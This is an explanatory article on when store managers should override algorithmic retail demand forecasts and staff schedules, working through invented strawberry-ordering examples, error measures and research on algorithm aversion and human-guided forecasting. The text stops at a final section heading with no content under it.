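# When managers should be allowed to override algorithmic forecasts: evidence from retail demand forecasting and labour scheduling

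## How retail forecasting and scheduling systems work, and where managers can intervene

Retail demand forecasting means estimating how much of each product customers will want to buy in each shop, often day by day. Large retailers use software for this because there are too many forecasts to make by hand. Walmart alone has more than one billion combinations of product and store, according to *Retail forecasting*, a review of research and company practice (Fildes, Ma and Kolassa, 2018). Software also turns the forecasts into orders for goods and staff schedules. Most retailers let someone change the software's output before it takes effect. This change is called an override, and permission to make it is called an override right.

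An override's effect depends on where in the calculation a manager makes it, so this section follows one small supermarket's numbers from start to finish. The supermarket and its figures are invented.

### From past sales to an order

A supermarket sells strawberries in 400-gram punnets. Each distinct product is called a stock-keeping unit, or SKU, so a 250-gram punnet would be a different SKU. The tills record how many punnets the shop sells each day, and the forecasting program relates those past sales to the factors that affected them. The retailer controls some of these factors, chiefly prices and promotions. It knows the dates of others, such as public holidays and big matches, but cannot change them. For weather, the program has to use a forecast that may itself be wrong. The program then predicts sales for each SKU, shop and day, such as 40 punnets on Friday, 60 on Saturday and 50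 on Sunday.

A stock rule then turns the forecast into an order. Retailers call this step replenishment, and a common form of the rule is:

order = forecast demand until the next delivery + safety stock − stock in the shop or on its way

Safety stock is a buffer for days when demand exceeds the forecast. Suppose Friday morning's delivery of strawberries has to last until Monday and forecast demand for that period is 150 punnets. The shop wants 20 punnets in reserve and still has 25 in the cooler, so the rule gives an order of 150 + 20 − 25 = 145. Strawberries come in cases of 12, so the program rounds up to 13 cases.

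An order can go wrong at this step even when the forecast is fine. The right buffer depends on both the expected level of demand and how high demand might plausibly climb. Fildes and colleagues warn that most commercial systems calculate that upper range incorrectly, though they admit their evidence is anecdotal.

### From expected customers to shifts

Staff scheduling also starts from a forecast, of sales or customer traffic in short intervals. Hendry's *Workforce Management*, a teaching text on technology policy, imagines a coffee shop whose program divides the next ten days into 15-minute intervals and revises the forecast every hour. The forecast shows a rush on Thursday from 6:45 to 9 p.m. because Thursdays are usually busy, a school football match ends at about 6:30, the evening should be dry and a coupon is about to expire.

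Scheduling systems convert forecast customer numbers into hours of work using work standards, which are the times a retailer allows for each task. The clothing chain Ann Taylor studied its stores for a year to set its standards, and settled on three seconds for greeting a customer and 32 for folding a sweater, according to an older article in Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal. A supermarket might allow two minutes per customer at the till. If it forecasts 90 customers between five and six on Saturday, it needs 180 minutes of till work, or three cashiers for that hour. Cleaning and opening up add hours that hardly depend on the number of customers.

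An optimiser, a program that searches for the best arrangement under a set of limits, then assigns people to shifts. *Retail Labor Scheduling* (2004), an article from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, describes one design that minimises the total of payroll cost and penalties for broken rules or ignored preferences. The schedule has to account for who is available and who can run a till, legal limits on how late minors may work, union rules such as a four-hour minimum shift, and the store's budget. These problems quickly become large. In the article's example, scheduling a restaurant with three work areas, 150 potential employees and 30 shifts would take about 100,000 variables and 3,000 constraints. The manager reviews the finished schedule and puts it into operation.

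### Where people step in

People can intervene at four points, and the two calculations match closely enough to share a table.

| Point | Ordering strawberries | Scheduling cashiers | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | Mark a day when the shelf was empty | Correct an employee's availability | Head-office planner; store manager for availability |
| Forecast (input override) | Raise Saturday's expected demand | Raise Saturday's expected customers | Head-office planner or merchant; in some chains the store manager |
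| Order or schedule (output override) | Change 13 cases to 15 | Add, move or cut a shift | Store manager |
| Last-minute change | Put out fewer punnets than planned | Replace a cashier who calls in sick | Restocking worker; store manager |

Correcting source data can matter as much as overriding a forecast, although it is not strictly an override because the algorithm has not yet produced anything to change. Tills record sales, which fall short of demand whenever the shelf is empty. If a program treats a sold-out Sunday as a day of low demand, it will order too little the next week. *Post-script*, Fildes, Kolassa and Ma's 2021 update of the review, explains that the COVID-19 pandemic made this a large job, because retailers had to mark closures, empty shelves and the panic buying before them as periods that the forecast should ignore.

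Suppose the store manager hears of a village fête on Saturday. She can make an input override, which means changing the forecast and letting the algorithm recompute the rest. If she raises Saturday's forecast from 60 punnets to 90, the rule gives 180 + 20 − 25 = 175, and the program orders 15 cases. Or she can make an output override, which means changing the order itself from 13 cases to 15, and the store receives the same delivery of strawberries.

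After an input override, the program still subtracts the stock in the cooler and rounds to whole cases. When scheduling staff, it still keeps to the budget and the legal limits. The changed forecast also stays on file, so somebody can compare it with what customers bought. An output override skips those calculations and leaves the forecast as it was. It is the better tool when the problem has nothing to do with demand, such as when the cooler has broken down or two employees cannot work the same shift.

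Real systems offer both input and output overrides. The documentation of Workday, a software vendor, describes an input override for staffing in which a user multiplies the forecast to allow for a special event, then presses a button to generate labour demand from the adjusted forecast. For stock, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic ordering, reports that store managers overrode both the timing and quantity of the system's output, postponing orders that it recommended and placing others that it did not. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2024) studies a grocery chain of more than 500 stores where managers can override an AI tool's demand forecasts and its labour schedules.

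Firms differ in who may override a forecast. Most changes are made at head office by demand planners, who monitor forecasts for a range of products across many stores. There are few of them. One convenience chain that Fildes and colleagues interviewed had three for several hundred stores. Merchants, who choose and buy a category of goods for the whole chain, often have a say over new products, whose forecasts rely heavily on judgement because they have no sales history. Store managers tend to make smaller changes later in the process, and they know more about local conditions than head office does. Finally, the worker who fills the shelf or vending machine may decide on the spot how much to put in.

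Some firms override their system's forecasts only in exceptional cases, while others do so routinely. In a convenience sample of about eight companies from 2018, Fildes and colleagues found that a household-goods retailer adjusted about 5% of its system's forecasts, a food retailer 40%, and another company in the food group 99%. No retailer with physical shops in the sample ran its forecasting software fully automatically. Because the sample is small and was not randomly selected, the range is more informative than any single figure.

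### How to tell whether a change helped

A forecast error is actual demand minus forecast demand, so it is positive when customers wanted more than was forecast. For example, a manager might make small changes to all three of the software's numbers for an ordinary weekend without a fête.

| | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual demand | 46 | 57 | 38 |
| Software's forecast | 40 | 60 | 50 |
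| Software's error | +6 | −3 | −12 |
| Manager's forecast | 44 | 59 | 52 |
| Manager's error | +2 | −2 | −14 |

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. For the software, it is (6 + 3 + 12) / 3 = 7 punnets. Mean squared error (MSE) squares each error before averaging, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. Here it is (36 + 9 + 144) / 3 = 63. Bias is the average error with the signs kept. It is (6 − 3 − 12) / 3 = −3, meaning that the forecasts were three punnets a day too high on average. Three days of data cannot establish a real bias, and a retailer would want months.

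The manager's changes lower the MAE to 6, raise the MSE to 68 and move the average error to about −4.7. Forecast value added is the gain in accuracy from a human step, which for error measures such as MAE and MSE is the error before the step minus the error after it. Her changes improved the forecast by 7 − 6 = 1 punnet per day when measured by MAE, but made it worse when measured by MSE, with a value added of 63 − 68 = −5. MSE squares the errors, so her larger miss on Sunday outweighs her improvements on Friday and Saturday.

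Whether an override appears to improve a forecast can depend on the error measure, and the usual measures have known faults. Fildes and colleagues point out that forecasting the median of the possible outcomes minimises expected MAE, while forecasting the mean minimises expected MSE. The median and mean can differ widely for a slow-selling SKU. If a shop sells none of a particular garden hose on most days and two on an occasional Saturday, a forecast of zero every day may well have the lowest MAE, but a retailer that followed it would never stock the hose. Most of the companies in the review tracked percentage errors, which are undefined on days with no sales. The review's advice to report bias alongside accuracy seems sound for judging people as well as software.

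To measure forecast value added, the firm must also save the forecast from before a person adjusted it. This is easy with input overrides. An output override produces no second forecast to score, so the firm has to judge it by leftover stock, empty shelves or idle hours. Even with input overrides, a more accurate forecast does not necessarily raise profit.

### Older and newer forecasting methods

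The standard older method is exponential smoothing, which forecasts a product's sales from a weighted average of its past sales, with more weight on recent ones. Each SKU in each shop gets its own small model. The machine-learning methods that do well in retail usually train one model on thousands of sales series together, so the effect of a price cut on one brand of yoghurt can inform the forecast for another. Many of them use gradient-boosted trees, which combine many sets of simple decision rules, each trained to correct errors left by the sets before it.

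The best-known comparison of forecasting methods is a public contest on Walmart data. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes how 5,507 teams forecast four weeks of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten stores. Only 7.5% of the teams beat the best of the organisers' standard methods, a version of exponential smoothing. The winner beat that method by 22.4% overall. Nearly all the top entries trained one model across many series.

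However, the gains came mostly from forecasts of large totals. The top 50 teams improved on exponential smoothing by an average of 40% for total sales across all ten stores, but by only about 3% for individual products. Fildes and colleagues add that the winning entry beat exponential smoothing in only 58.5% of the series for a single product in a single store. Store managers work at this level, where even excellent software leaves a lot of error. Much of that error may be random, in which case managers couldn't predict it either.

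*Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025) also found that boosted trees beat neural networks in most of its tests on retail sales data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that supply chains still widely use exponential smoothing and related methods because they are simple and easy to deploy. In a trade-press opinion column, *The Real AI Story in Grocery Is Happening in Forecasting*, Madison (2026) writes about two large American grocers. He says that Kroger feeds loyalty-card data and customers' responses to promotions into forecasts that update continuously, and that Walmart links its forecasts directly to stock and prices. He does not say how many other retailers work like this.

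Madison also remarks that, until recently, much fresh food forecasting depended on the judgement of experienced store teams. Newer programs use weather, school terms and local event calendars, which cover part of what those teams used to supply. They will still miss a fête that nobody entered in a calendar. A manager who knows about it has private information, meaning relevant information that is missing from the algorithm's data, and she can use it by overriding the forecast. But she can also do so when she has no such information. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in *Management Science* notes that people sometimes hold valuable information that an algorithm lacks, yet their overrides frequently make its results worse. A retailer that allows overrides gets both kinds of change, so it needs to work out when a manager knows something the system does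 not and when she is likely to spoil a good forecast.

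## When an override improves a forecast

Private information alone isn't enough to make a forecast better. Written out in full, the argument for override rights has four premises:

1. The manager has private information.
2. The information bears on demand for the product in question.
3. She can tell when it matters and when it does not.
4. She turns it into a change of about the right size.

Three situations at the supermarket that sells strawberries show how each premise can hold or fail. In the first, the council is about to close the road outside the shop for a weekend to mend a water main. In the second, the village is holding a summer fête on Saturday. In the third, nothing unusual has happened, but the manager has a vague feeling that trade is picking up.

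### A road closure, a fête and a feeling

The road closure is the best candidate for private information, because the manager has had a letter from the council and nobody has entered the roadworks in the forecasting program. The fête is less certain. If it falls on the same Saturday every June, last year's sales already include it, and a program that adjusts for the time of year may have raised the forecast. A manager who then adds her own allowance counts the fête twice. The feeling about trade is the weakest candidate, because she probably formed it by watching a busy shop, and the tills recorded the same trade. She may also have noticed something the tills can't record, such as new families at the school gate, but unless she can say what it is, nobody can check whether the forecast already allows for it.

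Radiologists who work with AI make a similar mistake. In a working paper quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the overlap between the two. They concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have them share it. Radiology is very different from retail ordering, but the overlap problem is the same whenever a person and a program draw on much of the same evidence.

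Even real private information may not bear on demand for the product. The road closure will keep passing drivers away, but it may also stop villagers from driving to a bigger supermarket, so the manager can't be sure that sales will fall. The fête will bring people into the village, but it may have its own strawberry stall. Her feeling that trade is picking up gives her no reason to raise the forecast for strawberries rather than charcoal.

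The closure and the fête have known dates, so the manager can change the forecast for those days and leave the rest alone. When she acts on a feeling, she has no dates to go by and may well add a few punnets every day until the feeling passes.

The hardest part is estimating the size of the change. The manager may remember last year's fête, but perhaps she has never run the shop with the road closed, and it is hard to turn a vague feeling into a number of punnets. Walton College, the University of Arkansas's business school, describes one remedy, which Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen call human-guided learning. The forecaster only flags a special event, such as a promotion or a holiday, and the algorithm estimates its effect. In a related method, integrative judgment learning, the forecaster also estimates how strong the effect will be before the algorithm takes over. The researchers tested their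 approach on a partner firm's data, covering more than 3 million events. Human-guided learning was not always the most accurate method, but it did very well given how little information it let the forecaster enter.

Human-guided learning needs data on earlier events of the same kind. A chain with several hundred shops will have records of many fêtes, even if each village holds only one a year. Road closures vary much more, so the manager may have to guess the size of the effect on demand herself.

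### How good the changes have to be

Let *e* be the algorithm's forecast error, and let *a* be the manager's adjustment, which is positive when she raises the forecast. Her own error is then *e* − *a*. Its square is *e*² − 2*ae* + *a*², and the algorithm's squared error is *e*². Writing E[ ] for the average over many forecasts, the override therefore has this effect:

change in mean squared error = E[*a*²] − 2E[*ae*]

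Overrides reduce the expected squared error when **E[*ae*] exceeds half of E[*a*²]**, where *a* is the manager's change to the forecast and *e* is the actual value minus the algorithm's forecast. Changing forecasts adds E[*a*²] to the expected squared error, and this amount grows with the square of the change. It also subtracts 2E[*ae*], which is large when the manager's big increases fall on days when the algorithm's forecast was far too low.

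A manager's override improves a single forecast if it moves the forecast in the right direction by less than twice the algorithm's error. If the software is 20 punnets too low, any increase below 40 helps, although 20 is best. The manager therefore has quite a lot of room to misjudge the size of the override for a big event, but much less on an ordinary day. If the software is only 3 punnets too low, adding 10 makes the forecast worse.

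The same formula shows how reliable her information has to be. Suppose a customer mentions a coach party on Saturday that would buy 30 punnets, but he may have the wrong week. If the customer is right with probability *p*, and the forecast is otherwise correct, adding all 30 changes the expected squared error by 900 × (1 − 2*p*), which reduces the error only if he is right more than half the time. Adding 30*p* is always better than adding nothing, so if the chance is 40%, she should add 12.

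Rekik and colleagues (2017) study doubtful signals like this one in a model of stock ordering, where the manager's information may be wrong and she may or may not trust it. They show that adjusting an order is mathematically equivalent to revising the demand forecast and calculating a new order from it. An output override for the coach party is therefore equivalent to a revised forecast.

Her judgement will also be noisy, so her adjustment is the sum of the true effect of what she knows, *s*, and a random misjudgement, *n*, that is unrelated to anything else. Then E[*ae*] equals E[*s*²], E[*a*²] equals E[*s*²] + E[*n*²], and the condition becomes E[*s*²] > E[*n*²]. The effects she knows about have to be larger, in mean square, than her mistakes in estimating them. The ordinary randomness of strawberry sales does not affect this comparison, so a product that is hard to forecast is no better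 a candidate for overrides than an easy one, unless the manager can explain some of the difficulty.

Suppose the fête falls on the first of four Saturdays, and the manager raises that day's forecast by exactly the right amount. On each of the other three, she adds 10 punnets because trade seems to be picking up.

| Saturday | Algorithm's error | Adjustment | Error after override |
|---|---|---|---|
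| 1 (fête) | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| 2 | −5 | +10 | −15 |
| 3 | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| 4 | +5 | +10 | −5 |

Here E[*ae*] is 100 and E[*a*²] is 175, so the overrides narrowly pass the test. They change the mean squared error by 175 − 200 = −25, from 112.5 to 87.5.

This improvement is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. The algorithm's errors average +5, so a program that added 5 punnets every Saturday would also have reduced the mean squared error to 87.5. The manager's changes don't improve the mean absolute error, which stays at 7.5 punnets. A retailer that looks only at the total can't tell whether a manager knows about fêtes or is compensating for software that forecasts too low. If the software forecasts too low, the retailer would do better to fix it directly.

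The retailer could shrink all of this manager's adjustments by multiplying them by a common factor *k*. The best factor is E[*ae*] / E[*a*²], which is 100/175, or about 0.57, and it reduces the mean squared error to about 55.4. Overrides help at full size exactly when this factor is above one half. Alternatively, the retailer could keep only the fête adjustment, which reduces the mean squared error to 12.5. Shrinking does worse because it treats all four Saturdays alike, cutting the correct fête adjustment from 20 to about 11 to limit the damage on the other days.

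Selecting overrides can therefore matter more than shrinking them, but it is also riskier. The best common factor can't make these four forecasts worse than the algorithm's, whereas keeping only the second Saturday's adjustment would raise the mean squared error to 162.5. Both calculations use hindsight. In practice, a retailer has to pick out the good overrides before it knows what customers will buy, for example by accepting only changes that come with a named event and a date. A limit on overrides, which researchers have tested with vending machines, might also encourage people to save them for the days that matter.

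Some evidence suggests that firms can spot bad overrides in advance, though it comes from pricing rather than forecasting. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at Zalando, a large European online retailer where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. They found that managers' interventions could reduce profit, especially those the researchers had predicted would do badly.

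### Why people average when they should select

People don't seem to be good at choosing which forecasts to override without help. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) argues that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and keep the weight the same whether or not they know anything useful. The paper calls this naive advice weighting. It differs from algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better, because someone with no aversion could still use a constant weight.

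Suppose the software forecasts 60 punnets every Saturday and the manager always averages its forecast with her own. On the Saturday of a fête, she correctly forecasts 80, so she enters 70 and orders too little. On an ordinary Saturday, she forecasts 70 out of general optimism when 60 is right, so she enters 65 and orders too much. By always averaging, she gives her own forecast the same weight whether or not her information is valuable.

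In a year of 52 Saturdays with one fête, using the software's forecast every Saturday gives a total squared error of 20² = 400, all from the fête. (These totals leave out random variation in demand, which would add the same expected amount to each.) Averaging the two forecasts every Saturday raises the total to 1,375, because it cuts the fête's squared error to 100 but adds 25 on each of the other 51 Saturdays. Giving her own number the best constant weight, about 7%, would remove only about 7% of the software's squared error. If she instead used her own number on the fête Saturday and the software's on all the others, the total would be zero.

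Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for a bias toward naive advice weighting in an online experiment. Participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They showed this bias, and it raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

A second experiment tested feature transparency, which means telling users which inputs the algorithm uses. This works even with a black box, because users don't need to be told how the algorithm combines the inputs. Participants became better at judging when and how to deviate from the algorithm, and prediction error fell by 25%. If the supermarket's screen listed past sales, prices, public holidays and weather, for example, the manager could see that the forecast already accounted for Saturday's sunshine but not for the roadworks.

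The intervention in the third experiment was designed to move participants away from averaging altogether. It encouraged them to use only their private information when deciding how far to deviate from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%. For the strawberries, this would mean starting from 60 and estimating how many punnets the fête will add, rather than estimating Saturday's total and averaging it with the software's forecast. The 25% and 34% figures come from separate experiments, so the difference between them isn't a clean measure of what the extra step added.

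A list of the algorithm's inputs seems easy to provide, and I expect few retailers would regret showing one, but it can mislead managers. The list may omit "village fête" even though past sales already reflect the effect of an annual fête. The algorithm may also make poor use of an input that is on the list. Explaining more about how the algorithm works may not solve the problem. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues gave laboratory participants identical advice from algorithms that differed in complexity and in how much the participants could learn about them. People who thought an algorithm was too simple used its advice much less.

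*Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) appears to support the averaging that Balakrishnan and colleagues warn against. It combined simple statistical models with managers' judgement in five business forecasting situations. The combination always beat either one alone, explaining 16% more of the variation on average than the better of the two, and Blattberg and Hoch considered a rule of "50% model + 50% manager". Both results can be true. Averaging two forecasts cancels some of their separate mistakes, so it can easily beat relying on one of them every time and still do much worse than giving the manager a large say on some days and none on others. The models of 1990 were also simple, which left managers more to add.

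### Turning a manager's forecast into an order

Even with an accurate demand forecast, a shop must still decide how much to order. Researchers often study this decision with the newsvendor problem, in which a shop orders only once, before it knows demand. Say a punnet of strawberries costs the shop £1 and sells for £2.50, and the shop throws away what it doesn't sell. Ordering one too few loses £1.50 of profit, while ordering one too many loses £1. The most profitable order on average is just enough to give the shop a 1.50 / (1.50 + 1.00) = 60% chance of meeting all demand.

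In two experiments by Schweitzer and Cachon, participants knew exactly how likely each level of demand was, but still consistently ordered too few units of high-profit products and too many of low-profit ones. Later researchers call this pattern pull-to-centre. One explanation Schweitzer and Cachon consider is that people start from average demand and don't move far enough away from it.

The same weakness can keep people from benefiting from private information. The National Science Foundation (2017), describing a project it funded, explains that laboratory participants who received a noisy signal about upcoming demand should have earned more than someone without it, but did not because they were poor at the calculation. The project therefore set out to have a person forecast demand and a computer work out the order.

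Flicker (2025), in *Managerial Insight and "Optimal" Algorithms*, proposes a method called FIND (Forecast to Individualized Normative Distribution). The manager gives a single number for demand. FIND uses past forecasts to correct her bias and turn the number into a probability distribution, which shows the range of possible demands and how likely each one is. The computer then uses that distribution to decide how much to order.

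As a simplified example, suppose the manager forecasts 90 punnets. On the nine past occasions when she forecast 90, customers wanted 66, 72, 75, 78, 80, 82, 84, 90 and 93. The average is 80, so she tends to forecast 10 too many. Demand was no more than 80 on five of the nine occasions (56%) and no more than 82 on six (67%), so the smallest order that reaches the 60% target is 82.

A manager's past forecasts are a better guide to how far off she tends to be than her own stated confidence, because people tend to be too sure. Ren and Croson, in *Overconfidence in Newsvendor Orders*, measured how precise participants believed their estimates to be, and found that overestimating this precision explained almost a third of the bias in their orders.

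Flicker tested FIND in eight experiments, and it outperformed every other ordering method he considered, including algorithmic benchmarks and orders people placed directly. In the last four, he conveyed the private information through images, colours and tones instead of numbers, to imitate the impressions a manager might pick up on the shop floor, and FIND did equally well.

FIND is more promising than feature transparency when a manager has only a vague feeling that trade is picking up. With feature transparency, she has to know what her information is before she can check it against a list. With FIND, she doesn't need to explain it. If her optimistic forecasts have tended to come before strong sales, the order will rise. If they haven't, her forecast should barely affect it. But FIND needs a record of her past forecasts and the sales that followed, and a manager who sees one fête a year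 will take a long time to build one for fêtes. The method therefore looks best suited to judgements she makes often, and least suited to the rare events where private information may be worth most.

### What a laboratory leaves out

In a laboratory, the experimenters choose how often participants hold useful information and how accurate it is, and those choices can decide the result. In the strawberry example, a manager who averages her forecast with the software's makes the year's forecasts much worse if there is one fête. With four such events, the same averaging makes no difference, and with ten it cuts the total squared error from 4,000 to 2,050. A retailer therefore shouldn't expect feature transparency to cut its own errors by 25%. The experiments are better evidence about how people use private information than about how much of it store managers have.

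Although the participants in such experiments are not managers, the findings on ordering may still apply to managers. Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann gave the newsvendor problem to experienced procurement managers and to students. The managers showed broadly the same pull-to-centre pattern as the students and made no better use of information or training, although those with more education or more senior jobs did better. However, the managers were solving a set problem, so the comparison doesn't measure what they would gain from knowing their own customers.

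Feedback is another difference. *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from the University of Alabama's Culverhouse College of Business, describes an experiment in which Deck and his colleagues let people choose a stock level and see the resulting profit every few seconds. Participants saw hundreds of outcomes instead of the usual few dozen, and their decisions moved closer to the optimum. A store manager sees the result of a Saturday order only once a week. If the strawberries sell out by noon, she doesn't learn how many customers wanted, so a bad habit could last for years without her noticing.

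A store manager also has reasons to change an order that have little to do with forecasting. Unlike a participant in an online experiment, she may have to face customers when a shelf is empty or explain spoiled fruit to a regional manager.

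## Why managers override without better information

The program at the village supermarket recommends ten cases of strawberries for Thursday's delivery, and the manager changes the order to eleven. There is no fête this week and the road is open. The records show a 10% increase but not why she made it, and she could have had any of four reasons:

- She is reacting to noise, meaning random variation that reveals nothing about future sales. Last week's strawberries happened to sell out a day early.
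- She distrusts the program after a visible error. In May it ordered far too few strawberries for a bank holiday, and she has added a case to most orders since.
- She is protecting herself from blame. Her regional manager asks about empty shelves but never about spoiled fruit.
- She is avoiding a cost that the program omits. Saturday is the shop's busiest day, so she would rather receive one of Saturday's cases on Thursday, when somebody has time to unpack it.

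Only the manager thinking about Saturday's unpacking has relevant information that the program lacks, and it concerns work in the shop rather than demand. A retailer that sees only the extra case doesn't know why the manager ordered it, so it can't tell whether to change the program, her training or the way it judges her performance.

### Reacting to noise

Suppose the program's forecasts are right on average, and one week's error doesn't help predict the next. The manager adds a share, *k*, of last week's error to this week's forecast. Her adjustment, *a*, is then unrelated to this week's error, *e*, so E[*ae*] is zero and the overrides add E[*a*²] to the mean squared error. If the program's mean squared error is 100, adding all of last week's error doubles it to 200, and adding half raises it to 125.

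Sometimes errors do persist, perhaps because a new housing estate has opened and the program is slow to catch up. Let *ρ* be the correlation between one week's error and the next. If the errors average zero and keep roughly the same size, her corrections have this effect:

change in mean squared error = program's mean squared error × (*k*² − 2*kρ*)

If a manager adds a fraction *k* of last week's forecast error to this week's forecast, her corrections help only if *k* is less than twice *ρ*, the correlation between one week's error and the next. The best choice is *k* = *ρ*. With a correlation of 0.2, adding a fifth of last week's error works best, and adding half of it makes the forecasts worse.

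A few weeks of strawberry sales are too few for a manager to estimate that correlation, but a program can estimate it from years of sales. Exponential smoothing already adjusts each forecast by a fixed share of the last error. A manager who adds her own correction for last week's error counts it twice, as she might with the annual fête.

### Distrust after a visible error

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They read information about real past applicants and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same information.

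Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they turned out. Others saw the model's forecasts and how those turned out, a third group did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves for ten more applicants, and earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the applicant's actual percentile.

In the experiments that used this task, people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Seeing their own mistakes did not make them significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when participants instead ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

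Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model do better. They were still among the least likely to choose it. Among those who saw the model do better, the reluctance was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

Pride alone doesn't explain why people avoided the model, because they also avoided it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. They seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, although that comparison is across separate experiments. If the difference is real, store managers may be hard to persuade, since the software replaces a judgement they used to make.

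Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants no private information, so choosing their own forecasts over the model's was a mistake by design. Participants also had to accept or reject the model for the whole task, whereas a store manager can follow the program on most orders and change a few.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three experiments which found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Giving managers the right to override might therefore reduce the distrust that leads to some overrides, but also allow others.

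Later research also suggests the aversion is less fixed. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a financial experiment by Kormylo and colleagues in which any initial aversion to algorithms soon disappeared. Greiner and colleagues asked people to estimate Airbnb prices, and those whose pay depended on performance relied more on the algorithm's advice. When Dargnies and colleagues told managers how well they had done at hiring, delegation to a hiring algorithm rose from 34% to 50%.

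Not every rejected recommendation shows aversion to algorithms. The same introduction describes a field study by Liu and colleagues of ride-sharing drivers, who were less likely to follow an algorithm's suggested location when it contradicted their own experience of that place and time, or when other drivers were doing something else. Some of those drivers may have been right. Naive advice weighting, the habit of always averaging one's own forecast with the algorithm's, can also appear in the records as distrust.

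### What happened when a retailer switched to AI

McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, studied distrust in the setting relevant here, where people adjust demand forecasts instead of choosing a forecaster outright. They ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system.

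The laboratory experiment varied whether participants believed a forecast came from AI or from a traditional model, and how well the forecasts performed. The AI label had no significant effect by itself. But when the forecasts performed poorly, participants made larger changes to those they believed came from AI. The label contained no information about demand, so better information can't explain the extra adjustment.

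The retailer's staff also reacted more strongly to poor performance from AI. Unlike the laboratory participants, they made larger adjustments to the AI's forecasts overall. McKinley and colleagues found that people in both settings adjusted less as the algorithm improved.

The researchers attribute the larger adjustments to disappointment. Aloysius, one of the team, says that people expect more from AI because they know it draws on a lot of data and complex methods, so they react more strongly when it fails. The laboratory results fit this explanation well. The field evidence is harder to interpret because the retailer's changeover, rather than random assignment, determined which forecasts came from AI. Some of the larger adjustments may have been a response to an unfamiliar tool and would have followed the introduction of any new system.

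Large adjustments aren't necessarily bad, either. The people in the study lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low, which is sensible if the errors persist. But for a given pattern of errors, there is one best share of the error to correct. If people correct a larger share when the forecast is labelled "AI", they must be correcting the wrong share with the label, without it, or both.

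However, adjustments shrank as performance improved. The model in the 2015 experiments never improved, so participants had no opportunity to regain confidence in it. A retailer that fixes its software's worst errors can expect fewer overrides, though perhaps not immediately.

### Fear of the empty shelf

A manager can believe an algorithm's forecast and still order too much. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*, a 2026 trade-press article, reports that American store managers frequently override accurate recommendations for fresh produce because they fear empty shelves. It adds that retailers' performance measures usually penalise missing stock much more heavily than spoilage.

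The article relies on Wolf, Harwood and Walkins (2026), in *The Food Operating System*, an assessment by ReFED, a food-waste non-profit, and The Spoon, a food-technology media company. The original is a little less critical of managers than the article. Wolf and colleagues write that managers frequently override recommendations "regardless of their technical accuracy", which includes inaccurate recommendations as well as accurate ones. In their chapter on retail, they say only that store teams "may override" recommendations that perform well.

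Wolf and colleagues drew on more than 40 interviews, published research and pilot projects, but did not independently verify what vendors told them. The retail chapter quotes executives from three companies that sell forecasting or ordering software, but no store managers. Vendors see many stores, but they also have a reason to blame disappointing results on their users. The assessment cites a 2016 academic study by Moussaoui and colleagues for the claim that retailers judge managers on full shelves. Together, these sources are decent evidence that managers have a motive to over-order, but weak evidence of how often they act on it.

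Wolf and colleagues give an example of the motive. If a manager orders less and some items run out by 4 p.m., she may get a bad score on an audit of what is in stock. If she orders too much and throws the surplus away, the store treats the loss as routine shrinkage, already budgeted for.

If a supermarket loses £1.50 on each missing punnet and £1 on each wasted one, the newsvendor calculation gives a best order with a 1.50 / (1.50 + 1) = 60% chance of meeting all demand. But the manager weighs the trouble each outcome brings her. If a missing punnet brings her nine times as much trouble as a wasted one, her best order is larger, with a 9 / (9 + 1) = 90% chance of meeting all demand.

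Suppose demand until the next delivery follows a normal distribution with a mean of 150 punnets and a standard deviation of 20, and the cooler is empty. The supermarket would want to order about 155 punnets, and the manager about 176. Her order costs the supermarket roughly £9 more in expected waste and lost profit than its own order would.

If she had much better information, so that the standard deviation fell to 10, the supermarket would want about 153 punnets and she would order about 163. Her excess would halve because she would need a smaller margin to feel safe, but it wouldn't disappear. If nobody ever blamed her for waste, she would over-order even with an excellent forecast, limited only by cooler space and her budget.

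But the supermarket may be underestimating the cost of running out. A customer who finds no strawberries might do her whole weekly shop elsewhere, and then a missing punnet costs far more than £1.50. If the true figure is £9, the manager's 90% is exactly right and the program is ordering too little. A retailer should work out what an empty shelf costs before concluding that its managers are too cautious.

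### Costs the program leaves out

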